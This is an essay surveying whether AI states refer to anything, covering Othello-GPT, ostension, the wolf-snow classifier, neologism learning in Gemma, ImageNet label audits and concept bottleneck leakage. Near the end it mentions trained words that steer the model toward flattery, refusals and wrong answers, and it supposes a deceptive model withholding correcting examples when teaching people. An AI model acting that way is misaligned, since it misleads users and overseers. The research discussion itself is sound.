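The main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that record whether each square is empty or holds a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. When they edited the activations to change a piece's owner, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that predicting text can produce states about something other than text, though they expect this only in limited domains. Othello is an especially favourable case because the list of moves determines the whole position, whereas writing about dogs doesn't determine the facts about dogs, and some of it is false.

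They are more confident about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. If people choose the more accurate answer from each pair, and training makes the chosen answers more probable, then training preserves internal states that help the model answer accurately. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. The model can still make mistakes, as the cells in the visual cortex do.

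Grindrod objects that such a minor procedure could hardly determine whether a system means anything, since pretrained models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether its states are about anything, because many simple organisms have states about their surroundings. I think this answers Grindrod, but the people who compare answers can still only choose the one they believe is more accurate. If they share a misconception, training will strengthen states that agree with it, much as it would with the labeller who mistook dark cows for horses.

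Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that even CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, has states that refer to anything in the world. They see nothing in its training that would favour tracking the world beyond what the matching task requires. If they are right, a feature that is active for photographs, logos and written words related to dogs might concern only patterns in pictures and captions.

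This seems too pessimistic given what they say about Othello. Keeping track of dogs is an efficient way to match many different pictures of dogs with many different captions, just as keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict moves. If that efficiency is enough to give Othello-GPT states about the board, it seems that it could also give CLIP states about dogs.

Their treatment of robots is more convincing. In the robot system SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into steps that a separate controller carries out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so attaching it to a body gives its states no new connection to the world. RT-2, by contrast, received further training in controlling a robot. This training could preserve a state because that state helped the robot pick up the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini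 Robotics as a more recent system whose training connects perception with action. They add that the contents of a model's states may not correspond to human concepts at all, because the pressures that shaped them were so different.

### Getting reference from other speakers

Many philosophers think that what a word refers to need not depend on what the speaker knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In fact, Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Marks that ants happened to leave in the sand would not refer to anyone, even if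 they spelled out the same sentence.

The same applies to general words. Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. "Beech" refers to beeches even when that person uses it, partly because ordinary speakers rely on experts to tell the trees apart.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may be in Luke's position. Its training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, so the objection that it receives only meaningless shapes is mistaken. Whether the model's own words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses them. They leave this open, although they think the way models take part in ordinary conversation is evidence that they belong. They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make it indeterminate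 what some of its words refer to. "Football", for example, refers to different games in Britain and the United States.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch (2025) develops the argument using Saul Kripke's theory of names. Someone first fixes what a name refers to, either by giving a description or by pointing at the thing, although pointing can also be ambiguous. Other people then pass the name along in a chain. Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to a pet aardvark would break the chain.

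This requirement is a problem if language models have no intentions, as Koch assumes for the sake of argument. But it can be read in several ways. A speaker might need to have a particular person in mind, or only to intend to refer to whoever other speakers refer to. On the weakest reading, the speaker need only lack the intention to use the name differently, and a system with no intentions meets that requirement automatically. Koch concludes that models can inherit reference at least for proper names and for a wider class of words that includes natural kind terms.

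*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the opposite conclusion. The same expression can refer to different things on different occasions, and on this view only the speaker's intention determines which. If someone says "I'll meet you at the bank", their intention determines whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution. The argument is stronger for ambiguous words like "bank" than for "Peano", because a name with one established use leaves less for the speaker's intention to determine.

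Even if the inheritance argument succeeds, it applies directly only to a model's words. The model's internal states are not part of a chain of speakers, because nobody has used them to talk to anyone. Suppose a model uses a single state for both elms and beeches. Its word "elm" could still refer to elms, just as it does for people who can't tell the trees apart, so learning what the word refers to would not tell a researcher that the state fails to distinguish them.

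### Harnad's demand for action

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, argues that text cannot supply the missing connection to the world. He distinguishes two ways to ground a word. In direct grounding, a learner interacts with things by trial and error and learns from the results which features matter. Someone might learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones this way. In indirect grounding, the learner gets a new category from a definition, but only if the words in the definition are already grounded for that learner.

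Harnad takes the dictionary study to show that a small, directly grounded vocabulary is enough to start from. A language model has grounded no words, so it can't start. He thinks it produces convincing text by exploiting patterns in the writing of people whose words are grounded, which he calls "cheating". He thinks real grounding requires a robot that could match a person both in conversation and in dealing with the things its words refer to.

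Harnad accepts that an ungrounded source can teach a grounded learner. People learn new words from dictionaries, for example, although dictionaries experience nothing. A language model's accurate description of a zebra is therefore no evidence that the model has a concept that refers to zebras.

This also weakens the comparison with uranium. A person who has never seen uranium has usually handled other metals and can use that experience to understand descriptions of uranium. A language model that learned only from text has no such experience to use in understanding any word. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case, though they don't think it prevents reference.

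Both positions require a history in which the system's success depended on how the world is. Harnad requires the system itself to act on things and learn from the results, while Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow people to correct its answers. I find it hard to see why only the first kind of correction could connect a state to the world, since both depend on how things are. But direct correction has a practical advantage because it doesn't depend on what people believe, just as a poisonous mushroom is harmful even if everyone thinks it is safe.

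Harnad was responding to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, who argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. People can learn from the world, whereas models start from content that people have already produced. A model can therefore produce true statements about the world because its human sources connected words to things. Harnad agrees that models depend on people in this way, but he thinks the paper's account of human experience is too abstract because it leaves out the ability to do things with what we perceive.

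Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, sets an even stricter standard, under which organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them. A robot with the abilities Harnad requires might still fall short if nothing mattered to it.

### Reference as a profile

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) objects to what he or she calls referential atomism, the assumption in many of these views that one word or state connects to one thing. A speaker who refers to Paris can usually tell the French city from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, and keep referring to the same city as the conversation moves on. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses that lets an expression pick out something.

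On this view, people can't look into each other's minds, so they judge whether someone refers to Paris by what that person does with the word. A language model has no memories of Paris, but it may have a derivative profile learned from human writing. This profile would be spread across many weights and activations and overlap with other profiles. Rhee accepts that a model's words may inherit their reference, but thinks inheritance doesn't explain how the model selects the right parts of a profile in a given context.

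The objection is useful to anyone naming features, since the feature someone labels "Paris" might be only part of what the model uses to track the city. But a profile is mostly evidence of what a speaker refers to, and it doesn't explain what makes the profile about the French city. Rhee traces that to people's dealings with the world. Without those dealings, a profile would be another set of relations that fits more than one thing.

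### Which facts would settle what a state refers to

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a text-only language model that is active whenever a passage mentions dogs. If Harnad is right, she can conclude without further tests that it doesn't refer to dogs, because the model has never interacted with one. She could still use the label "dog" to predict what the model will do. If the feature were in a robot, she would have to test whether the robot treats real dogs differently from foxes and toy dogs, and whether it learned to do so from the results of its own actions. If Floridi, Jia and Tohmé are right, she should look for the connection to dogs in the people who wrote the training text.

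If reference comes from other speakers, a researcher would need to find out where the model got the word "dog" and how the people who wrote the text used it. To learn about the feature as well as the word, she would also have to show how the feature contributes to the model's use of "dog", and whether it does the same for "wolf". If Rhee is right, the researcher should examine many features together, and check whether they keep track of the same dog through a long story and change appropriately when someone corrects a detail.

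The selection-based theory requires a researcher to look at a network's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose weights were set at random and happened to match those of a trained model exactly. The two networks would give the same outputs for every input, but according to the theory only the trained one would have states that refer to anything, because the other has no history of selection. Therefore, no experiment on the finished network alone could establish what its states refer to. The researcher would also need to know what the training data contained and what the training rewarded.

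With copies of the network saved at different stages of training, she could remove the state from each copy and record which answers got worse. In the 1,000-photograph example, removing the state would tend to worsen answers about horses and improve answers about dark cows, which would support the name "horse". If the developer had published only the finished network, she could still run the test on it, but would have to guess which photographs had shaped the state.

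## Teaching a concept by pointing to examples

Ostension is teaching what a word means by pointing to examples. A parent does this by pointing to a dog and saying "dog", and a researcher does something similar by training a network on labelled photographs. It seems to be the most direct way to connect a word with the world, because the learner is shown a dog or a picture of one rather than given more words. But the dog is also an animal, a pet, something brown and something on a lawn, and pointing doesn't show which of these the word refers to.

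### What the learner must already know

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". The definition is exact, but a learner could take "two" as a name for this particular group of nuts. Saying "This number is called 'two'" prevents the mistake only if the learner already understands "number". If the teacher explains "number" in other words, the learner has to understand those as well.

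Pointing works better when the learner knows what sort of word to expect. If a teacher points to an old photograph and says "That is called 'sepia'", a learner who knows that the teacher is explaining a colour word can learn a lot. A learner who doesn't know this might think that "sepia" means photographs, paper or old things. Wittgenstein compares this to showing someone the king in chess. "This is the king" explains what the piece does only to a person who already knows the game, or at least what a piece in a game is.

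To guess whether a teacher is pointing to a colour or a shape, a learner must already be familiar with the activities that accompany pointing to each. Wittgenstein illustrates this by asking the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. The gesture is much the same each time, but people do different things around it, such as comparing two blues or tracing an outline. Familiarity with these activities doesn't have to consist of words. Wittgenstein allows that someone could learn chess by watching, without ever formulating a rule.

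Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on other occasions and finds that speakers agree to it when they can see a rabbit and not otherwise. She can use "Gavagai" as a one-word sentence wherever she would say "Rabbit", but she doesn't know whether the word applies to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to the single scattered object that all rabbits together make up. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, and pointing to one means pointing to them all.

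To separate these meanings, the linguist would have to ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, or whether there are one or two gavagais here. She can't ask until she knows which of the speakers' expressions mean "same" and "one", and she has to interpret those expressions together with "gavagai". Quine notes that a linguist who translates the word as "rabbit" assumes that the speakers are enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and none for their parts.

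Both examples show that the learner must already know what kind of thing the teacher is naming. In the sepia example, a learner who lacks this knowledge can get it by seeing the word applied to a brown coat, but in the gavagai example no further scene would help. Williams (2008) says in *Gavagai again* that Quine wanted to draw the stronger conclusion that there is no fact about which of these things the word refers to. That doesn't follow from the lack of evidence alone, as the hieroglyph case showed.

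### Wolves in snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there wasn't, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

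At least four rules for using the word "wolf" fit the training photographs. The word could apply to wolves, to snow, only to pictures with both, or to pictures with either.

| Rule | Wolf on snow | Husky on grass | Wolf on grass | Husky on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Snow | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | No | No | No |
| Either | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The four rules give the same labels to wolves on snow and huskies on grass, the only kinds of picture in the training set. If the teacher adds a wolf on grass labelled "wolf", only the "wolf" and "either" rules still fit. Adding a husky on snow labelled "husky" then leaves only the "wolf" rule. The teacher can also use the same two pictures to test which rule a trained classifier follows. This classifier labelled the wolf without snow "husky" and the husky on snow "wolf", and only the "snow" rule gives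 both labels.

This works only because the list has just two properties, wolf and snow. Ribeiro and colleagues mention that a light background at the bottom of the picture had the same effect as snow, so a husky on a white carpet might also have been classified as a wolf. If we add light ground to the list, there are eight kinds of picture. The training set contains two of them, and a rule can give either answer for each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. Adding the wolf on grass and the husky on snow leaves 16 rules, where it left one when the list had two properties. With *n* properties there are 2ⁿ kinds of picture, and the number of rules that fit the training set is 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 2). With five properties, this is more than a billion.

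People have the same difficulty when they try to work out what a classifier has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course, ten predictions from a classifier that labeled images as wolves or huskies. It had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. These two mistakes would have settled the question for someone already considering whether the classifier was detecting wolves or snow. But only 12 students mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted it to work well in the real world.

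The researchers then showed the students the same pictures along with the parts that had most influenced each prediction. This time 25 students mentioned snow and only 3 trusted the classifier. The study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without this addition. Still, the students had the decisive pictures from the start, so many of them probably lacked the idea that snow might matter.

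Such mistakes also happen by accident. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls an image generator that added a human arm when asked for a dumbbell, because somebody was holding the dumbbell in every training photograph. Demichelis considers training on labelled examples a clear case of ostension, and compares the classifier that confused wolves with snow to Quine's linguist. The comparison is right about the role of the labels, but the two cases differ in practice. A few photographs of huskies on snow might have corrected the classifier, while no photograph could show the linguist whether "gavagai" means rabbits or their undetached parts.

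### Contrasts and shared habits

A teacher can often rule out a mistake by choosing contrasting examples, such as wolves on grass and huskies on snow. A negative example can even replace the positive one. Wittgenstein considers explaining "modest" by pointing to an arrogant man and saying that he is not modest. But a teacher can choose contrasts only for properties she has thought of, and examples from a single source may never include the contrasts she missed.

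Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort online posts about Christianity and atheism. It was right about 94.0% of the test posts from the collection it had learned from, but only 57.3% of the texts in a separate collection. After the researchers removed many of the words that didn't generalise and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original collection and rose to 69.0% on the separate one, so anyone testing only on the original collection would have chosen the classifier that generalised less well.

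People with no training in machine learning could also improve the classifier by marking words that seemed irrelevant to the subject, which took each of them less than four minutes per round. They had never seen the second collection, but they already knew roughly what Christianity and atheism are, so they could supply the distinctions missing from the examples.

Shared habits of attention also narrow the possible meanings. Parents pointing at a rabbit don't need to rule out "undetached rabbit parts", because they and their children both notice whole animals. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine described our sense of similarity as part of our animal nature. He thought natural selection had presumably shaped it, to the extent that it fits nature's regularities and makes our simple predictions succeed.

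A network doesn't have this evolutionary history, so its sense of similarity may differ from ours. The wolf classifier took its input from an early layer of an image network, where a band of white is probably much easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle, so snow may have been the easiest distinction for it to learn. A shared sense of similarity explains why a teacher and a learner agree, but it doesn't show that they are right.

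### Natural kinds and "grue"

Perhaps some rules fit the structure of the world better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that a kind is natural if it corresponds to a grouping that doesn't depend on humans, as the chemical elements seem to. If words tend to refer to natural kinds, as Lewis's account of eligibility suggests, we can set aside most of the billion rules. But this doesn't help with the wolf classifier, because frozen water seems at least as natural a kind as wolves. The line between wolves and huskies is also less natural than it looks, since many zoologists classify domestic dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf.

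The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" is a good test of this idea. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that we can't learn from experience unless we distinguish words like "green", which we can safely extend to new cases, from words like "grue", which we can't.

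Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers several ways to draw this distinction. One is to reject "grue" because its definition mentions a date. But suppose someone grew up with the word "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before the date and to green things not examined before it. For this person, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

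Goodman thought that "green" is better than "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions. This is a fact about our habits, which a network may not share. Someone who believes in natural properties can say instead that green things really resemble one another, while grue things don't. This may help explain why our word refers to green things, but it doesn't help us find out what a learner has learned, because a learner who had picked up "grue" would have given the same answers as everyone else so far.

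Networks are easier to test than people in one respect. A network that receives only a picture's pixels can't apply a rule about dates. If it also receives the date, a researcher can change the date and see whether the answer changes. But the network could still have learned a rule that matches "wolf" on every kind of picture anyone has tested and fails on a kind nobody has thought of.

### Teaching a language model a new word

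Language models can also learn words from examples. In neologism learning, researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

1. They added a new word and gave it the embedding of an existing word that had nothing to do with the concept, such as "accurate" or "single".
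2. They took ordinary questions and added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
3. They paired each question with an answer that showed the concept, written by a stronger model, and with one of Gemma's usual answers for contrast.
4. They adjusted the new embedding on 2,100 examples to make the first answer more probable, both in itself and compared with the usual one. The rest of the model stayed frozen.

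The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. The word can rely only on distinctions the frozen network can already make, much as the definition of "sepia" helps only someone who already knows about colours.

The researchers trained seven words for simple concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers. To measure how well each word worked, they calculated

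(score with the new word − usual score) ÷ (score of the training answers − usual score).

A score of 0% means the word changed nothing, and 100% means it had the full effect shown in the training answers. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. That word scored 98%, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences.

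The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although none of its training examples had described them. Gemma's description of the word trained on wrong answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers asked twelve open-ended questions about each word and had another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into a single instruction. They also asked Gemma for synonyms.

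A description like this could be made up, so they checked it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or a synonym and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
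| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. They also worked for more complex concepts, such as answers full of references to islands, and roughly matched or beat the training answers on four of five of these. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word was much less effective with Gemma, though it worked quite well with the far stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro.

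The descriptions did nearly as well as the words on average, but a high score doesn't guarantee a correct description. The instruction for wrong answers, which scored 127%, told the model to reply with something like a random word or string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. Such replies are wrong, but someone who asks for a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" probably expects "Sydney". The test measured only how wrong the answers were, so it couldn't distinguish false answers from gibberish.

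### Synonyms that work only for machines

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, and its suggestions included "lack". Although this seemed unrelated to brevity, adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe was little more than three ingredients and the word "Repeat". With Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the single-sentence word, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

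Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering. "Lack" also worked with Gemini, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on the new embedding. But both models come from Google and may have learned the association from similar data.

These synonyms show a limit of plug-in evaluation, which tests how a description affects a model but not what a person would understand by it. "Lack" does fairly well on the test, but someone who read in a report that a concept meant "lack" would not know that it had to do with short answers.

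The researchers also taught Gemma three words together, for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. English has no ordinary word for the third, which they call "likely". When asked for a likely answer, Gemma gave one 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with examples in the prompt. But 63% of its answers with the new word were also short, so, as with "wolf" and "snow", "likely" could have meant little more than "short".

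Combining the words helps to check whether the new word means anything besides "short". When the researchers asked for answers with numbers, 10% were also likely and 5% were short. When they asked for answers that were both likely and numerical, 24% were likely and only 4% were short, so the new word carries some meaning besides brevity. But 24% is far below the 67% for the new word alone. This suggests that short answers account for much of the word's success when used alone, or that answers with many numbers are harder to make likely.

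### Do we need new words for machine concepts?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give a more ambitious reason for teaching new words. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. Each has some concepts that the other lacks, and even concepts that seem to match probably differ in their details. If researchers give a machine's concept a familiar name, they will tend to assume that it works like the human concept.

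Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model named for its activity, which matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that nobody yet knows how it differs from the human concept. People could also combine the new word with ordinary ones, such as by asking for answers that are good by the machine's standards but short.

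The best evidence for their premise comes from games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game it won against Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think the program may have recognised a pattern on the board for which players had no concept. Schut and colleagues later found chess concepts in the program AlphaZero that were new to people, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

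The three researchers tried to capture one of Gemma's own concepts in a word. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" answers. The word had some effect, but the gap was small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. The results also don't show what Gemma bases its scores on. The "good" recipe for tiramisu was effusive and the "not good" one was a refusal, so the word might stand for helpfulness, rich language or a willingness to answer.

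Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that models that surpass us will probably use more concepts we lack, as AlphaGo may have done. They therefore disagree with people who expect the problem to disappear as larger models come to share our concepts. They cite the worm *C. elegans* in reply to others who think a complete map of a network's internal mechanisms would make new words unnecessary. Scientists have mapped every connection in the worm's nervous system, but this hasn't been enough to understand it.

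A harder objection is that ordinary language can already describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but point out how awkward it would be to talk about houses without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support their title's claim that we can't understand AI without them. The later experiments don't establish that claim either. The seven simple concepts all began as instructions in ordinary English, so it is not surprising that English descriptions could reproduce most of them. Even "likely" has an English definition, though people can't tell which answers fit it just by reading them.

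Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Someone still has to teach people what a new word means, and if existing words can't explain it, the teacher must rely on examples. People would then face the same problem as the wolf classifier, except that the distinctions they need might be ones no human has ever drawn.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that models could do some of the teaching. A chess model, for example, might work out what a player already understands, choose puzzles just beyond that level and answer questions about a new concept. It could also provide a contrasting example as soon as the player made a mistake. But the method depends on the model's cooperation, and Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong tool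 for a deceptive model. If the model chose all the examples, it could leave out the ones that would correct a misunderstanding, and the player might solve every puzzle without discovering the misunderstanding.

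## What a label attached to an image or sensor reading records

A perception-linked label is a word that a person or a machine attaches to an image, a sound or a sensor reading after examining it. A photograph labelled "dog" offers only an indirect check against the world, because the person who chose the word looked at a picture and not at the animal. A camera, a collection of pictures, an annotator and a list of permitted words all come between the dog and the answer that a network learns to give, and a mistake at any of these steps can end up in the label.

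### From the object to the training target

Researchers have repeatedly audited ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, so its mistakes are unusually well documented. Most use the 2012 version, which has 1,000 classes, more than a million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures for testing. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators made the labels. They took the classes from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns by meaning, and searched the web for each class by name. Then they showed paid online workers the results and a definition of the class, and asked which pictures contained an object of that class.

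A camera loses information about an object before anyone labels the image. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American species that non-experts can barely tell apart from it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The identification depended on where the picture came from, which the picture didn't show.

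Someone also has to choose which photographs go into the collection. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 34 of the 50 validation pictures for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. A feature that responded only to this building would look like a fairly good planetarium detector.

ImageNet's annotators then had to say only whether a picture contained, for example, a particular breed of terrier, without knowing that the list had 23 other breeds. If a search for one breed returned a picture of another, they would probably have accepted it, so the label depends heavily on the search that found the picture. Tsipras and colleagues later let annotators choose among several plausible labels. In 650 of 2,156 pictures with more than one object, most annotators picked a main object that didn't match ImageNet's label.

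Images can also fail to match the definition of their label. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but ImageNet's "sunglass" class shows sunglasses, which already have their own class.

Finally, training treats the word as the single correct answer for each picture. Kisel and colleagues describe a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least eleven other classes, including a desk and a printer. If a network answers "desk", that counts as an error even though the picture shows a desk.

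### What audits of ImageNet found

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new human labels for ImageNet's validation pictures in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). Recent models had improved much less on the new labels than on the original ones, which suggests that part of the reported progress came from learning ImageNet's quirks. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that wildlife experts found some animal classes almost completely mislabelled. Relabelling could not correct many of these errors, because the true species was not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

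The audits also disagreed with one another. By 2024, 57.2% of the validation pictures had been checked by more than one study, but only 33% of the whole set had the same labels in every study that checked them. Kisel and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies' different methods and interpretations of the class definitions.

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published new labels for all 50,000 pictures. Seven trained annotators worked on groups of similar classes, revised unclear definitions and drew boxes around prominent objects. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none from any class. This procedure is much more careful, but the annotators could see suggestions from models, and a mistaken definition in their shared table would have affected every picture of that class. Guo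 (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with those of Beyer and colleagues. For 86% of the pictures, the two sets agreed on whether the original label was right.

Guo also showed that models can help to find wrong labels. All 66 classifiers that Guo tested, which had learned from ImageNet's labels, gave answers that differed from the labels on the same 1,892 validation pictures. Among those on which annotators reached a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. But this method will tend to miss mistakes that also appear in the training labels. Many pictures in the "tiger cat" class show tigers, in both the training and the validation set, so a classifier could learn to call some tigers "tiger cats" and its answers would match the labels.

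A classifier may therefore have learned to recognise an object or only to predict its label, and there is evidence of both. Beyer and colleagues found that some models predicted people's new labels for the pictures better than the original labels did, even though the models had learned from the original labels. The comparison may favour the models, since the people were judging labels that models had proposed.

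Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite in some pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. These pictures also show a military uniform, which annotators consider the main object, but models still predict "pickelhaube". The researchers suspect that models learned from the collection that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmets rarely appear in pictures labelled "military uniform". If so, the models are predicting which search found the picture.

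### Naming units with labelled pictures

Researchers can also use labelled pictures to name the units of a trained network. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, an early automatic method for this, in 2017. They used Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, often pixel by pixel. The method has four steps.

1. Run the network on every picture and record where in the picture each unit is active.
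2. For each unit, keep only the places where its activity is in its top 0.5%.
3. Compare these places with the places people marked for each concept on the list, by dividing the area that belongs to both by the area that belongs to at least one.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest result, as long as it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit is active exactly on dogs' collars, every dog in the collection wears one, and the collar takes up a twentieth of the area that people marked as "dog". The unit's overlap with "dog" is then 0.05, which is enough for the method to give it that name. If "collar" were on the list, the method would choose it instead, because its overlap would be 1. Without "collar", the method will call the unit "dog", unless another word on the list, such as "neck", fits better.

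The method can only choose a name from its list or leave a unit unnamed when every overlap is small. The name also depends on the pictures used. The method named neuron 239 "pool-table" with one collection and "horse" with another. A longer list helps, but somebody has to think of the new words and mark pictures for them.

### Models that predict named concepts first

Researchers can also decide on the names before training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each concept on a list and then works out its answer from these scores alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "yellow belly" and "black crown", and the answer is the species. The two stages are

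*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*),

where *x* is the picture, *ĉ* is the list of concept scores and *ŷ* is the answer. If the model has overlooked a yellow belly, a person can correct that score and have the second stage answer again.

In this design, the answer can depend on more than the named concepts, even though the design seems to rule this out. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen because a concept's score is usually a number such as 0.13 rather than a yes or no, and the difference between 0.13 and 0.08 can carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

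Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to give handwritten digits two scores, for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The collection contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value was always "no". A second network then had to tell from these two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so constant scores would have allowed an accuracy of only 50%, but the second network reached 69%. The scores still varied slightly with the shape of the digit, which helped the second network separate odd from even, but checking the "is a 4" score against the labels would not have revealed this.

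A model gains more from leaking information when the list omits a concept it needs. In another of their experiments, the answer depended on three independent properties, but the model had named scores for only two. It reached 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network given the correct values of the same two properties reached 0.875. The model's two named scores also carried information about the third property.

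Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much a model's score reveals about the answer with how much the correct label reveals:

leakage = |*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)| ÷ *H*(*y*)

Here *ĉ* is the model's score for one concept, *c* is its correct value and *y* is the correct answer. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before the concept is known, and *I* is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. For example, if the correct label for "yellow belly" removes 20% of the uncertainty about a bird's species and the model's score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3.

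The researchers also trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, giving the concept labels less weight in one of them. Both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers then replaced the models' concept scores with the correct values, as a person correcting the model would. The model trained with more weight on the labels did as well as its second stage could have done if trained on correct values. The other model fell 67 percentage points short of that. Although it had predicted every concept correctly, it had relied on something in its scores besides the named concepts.

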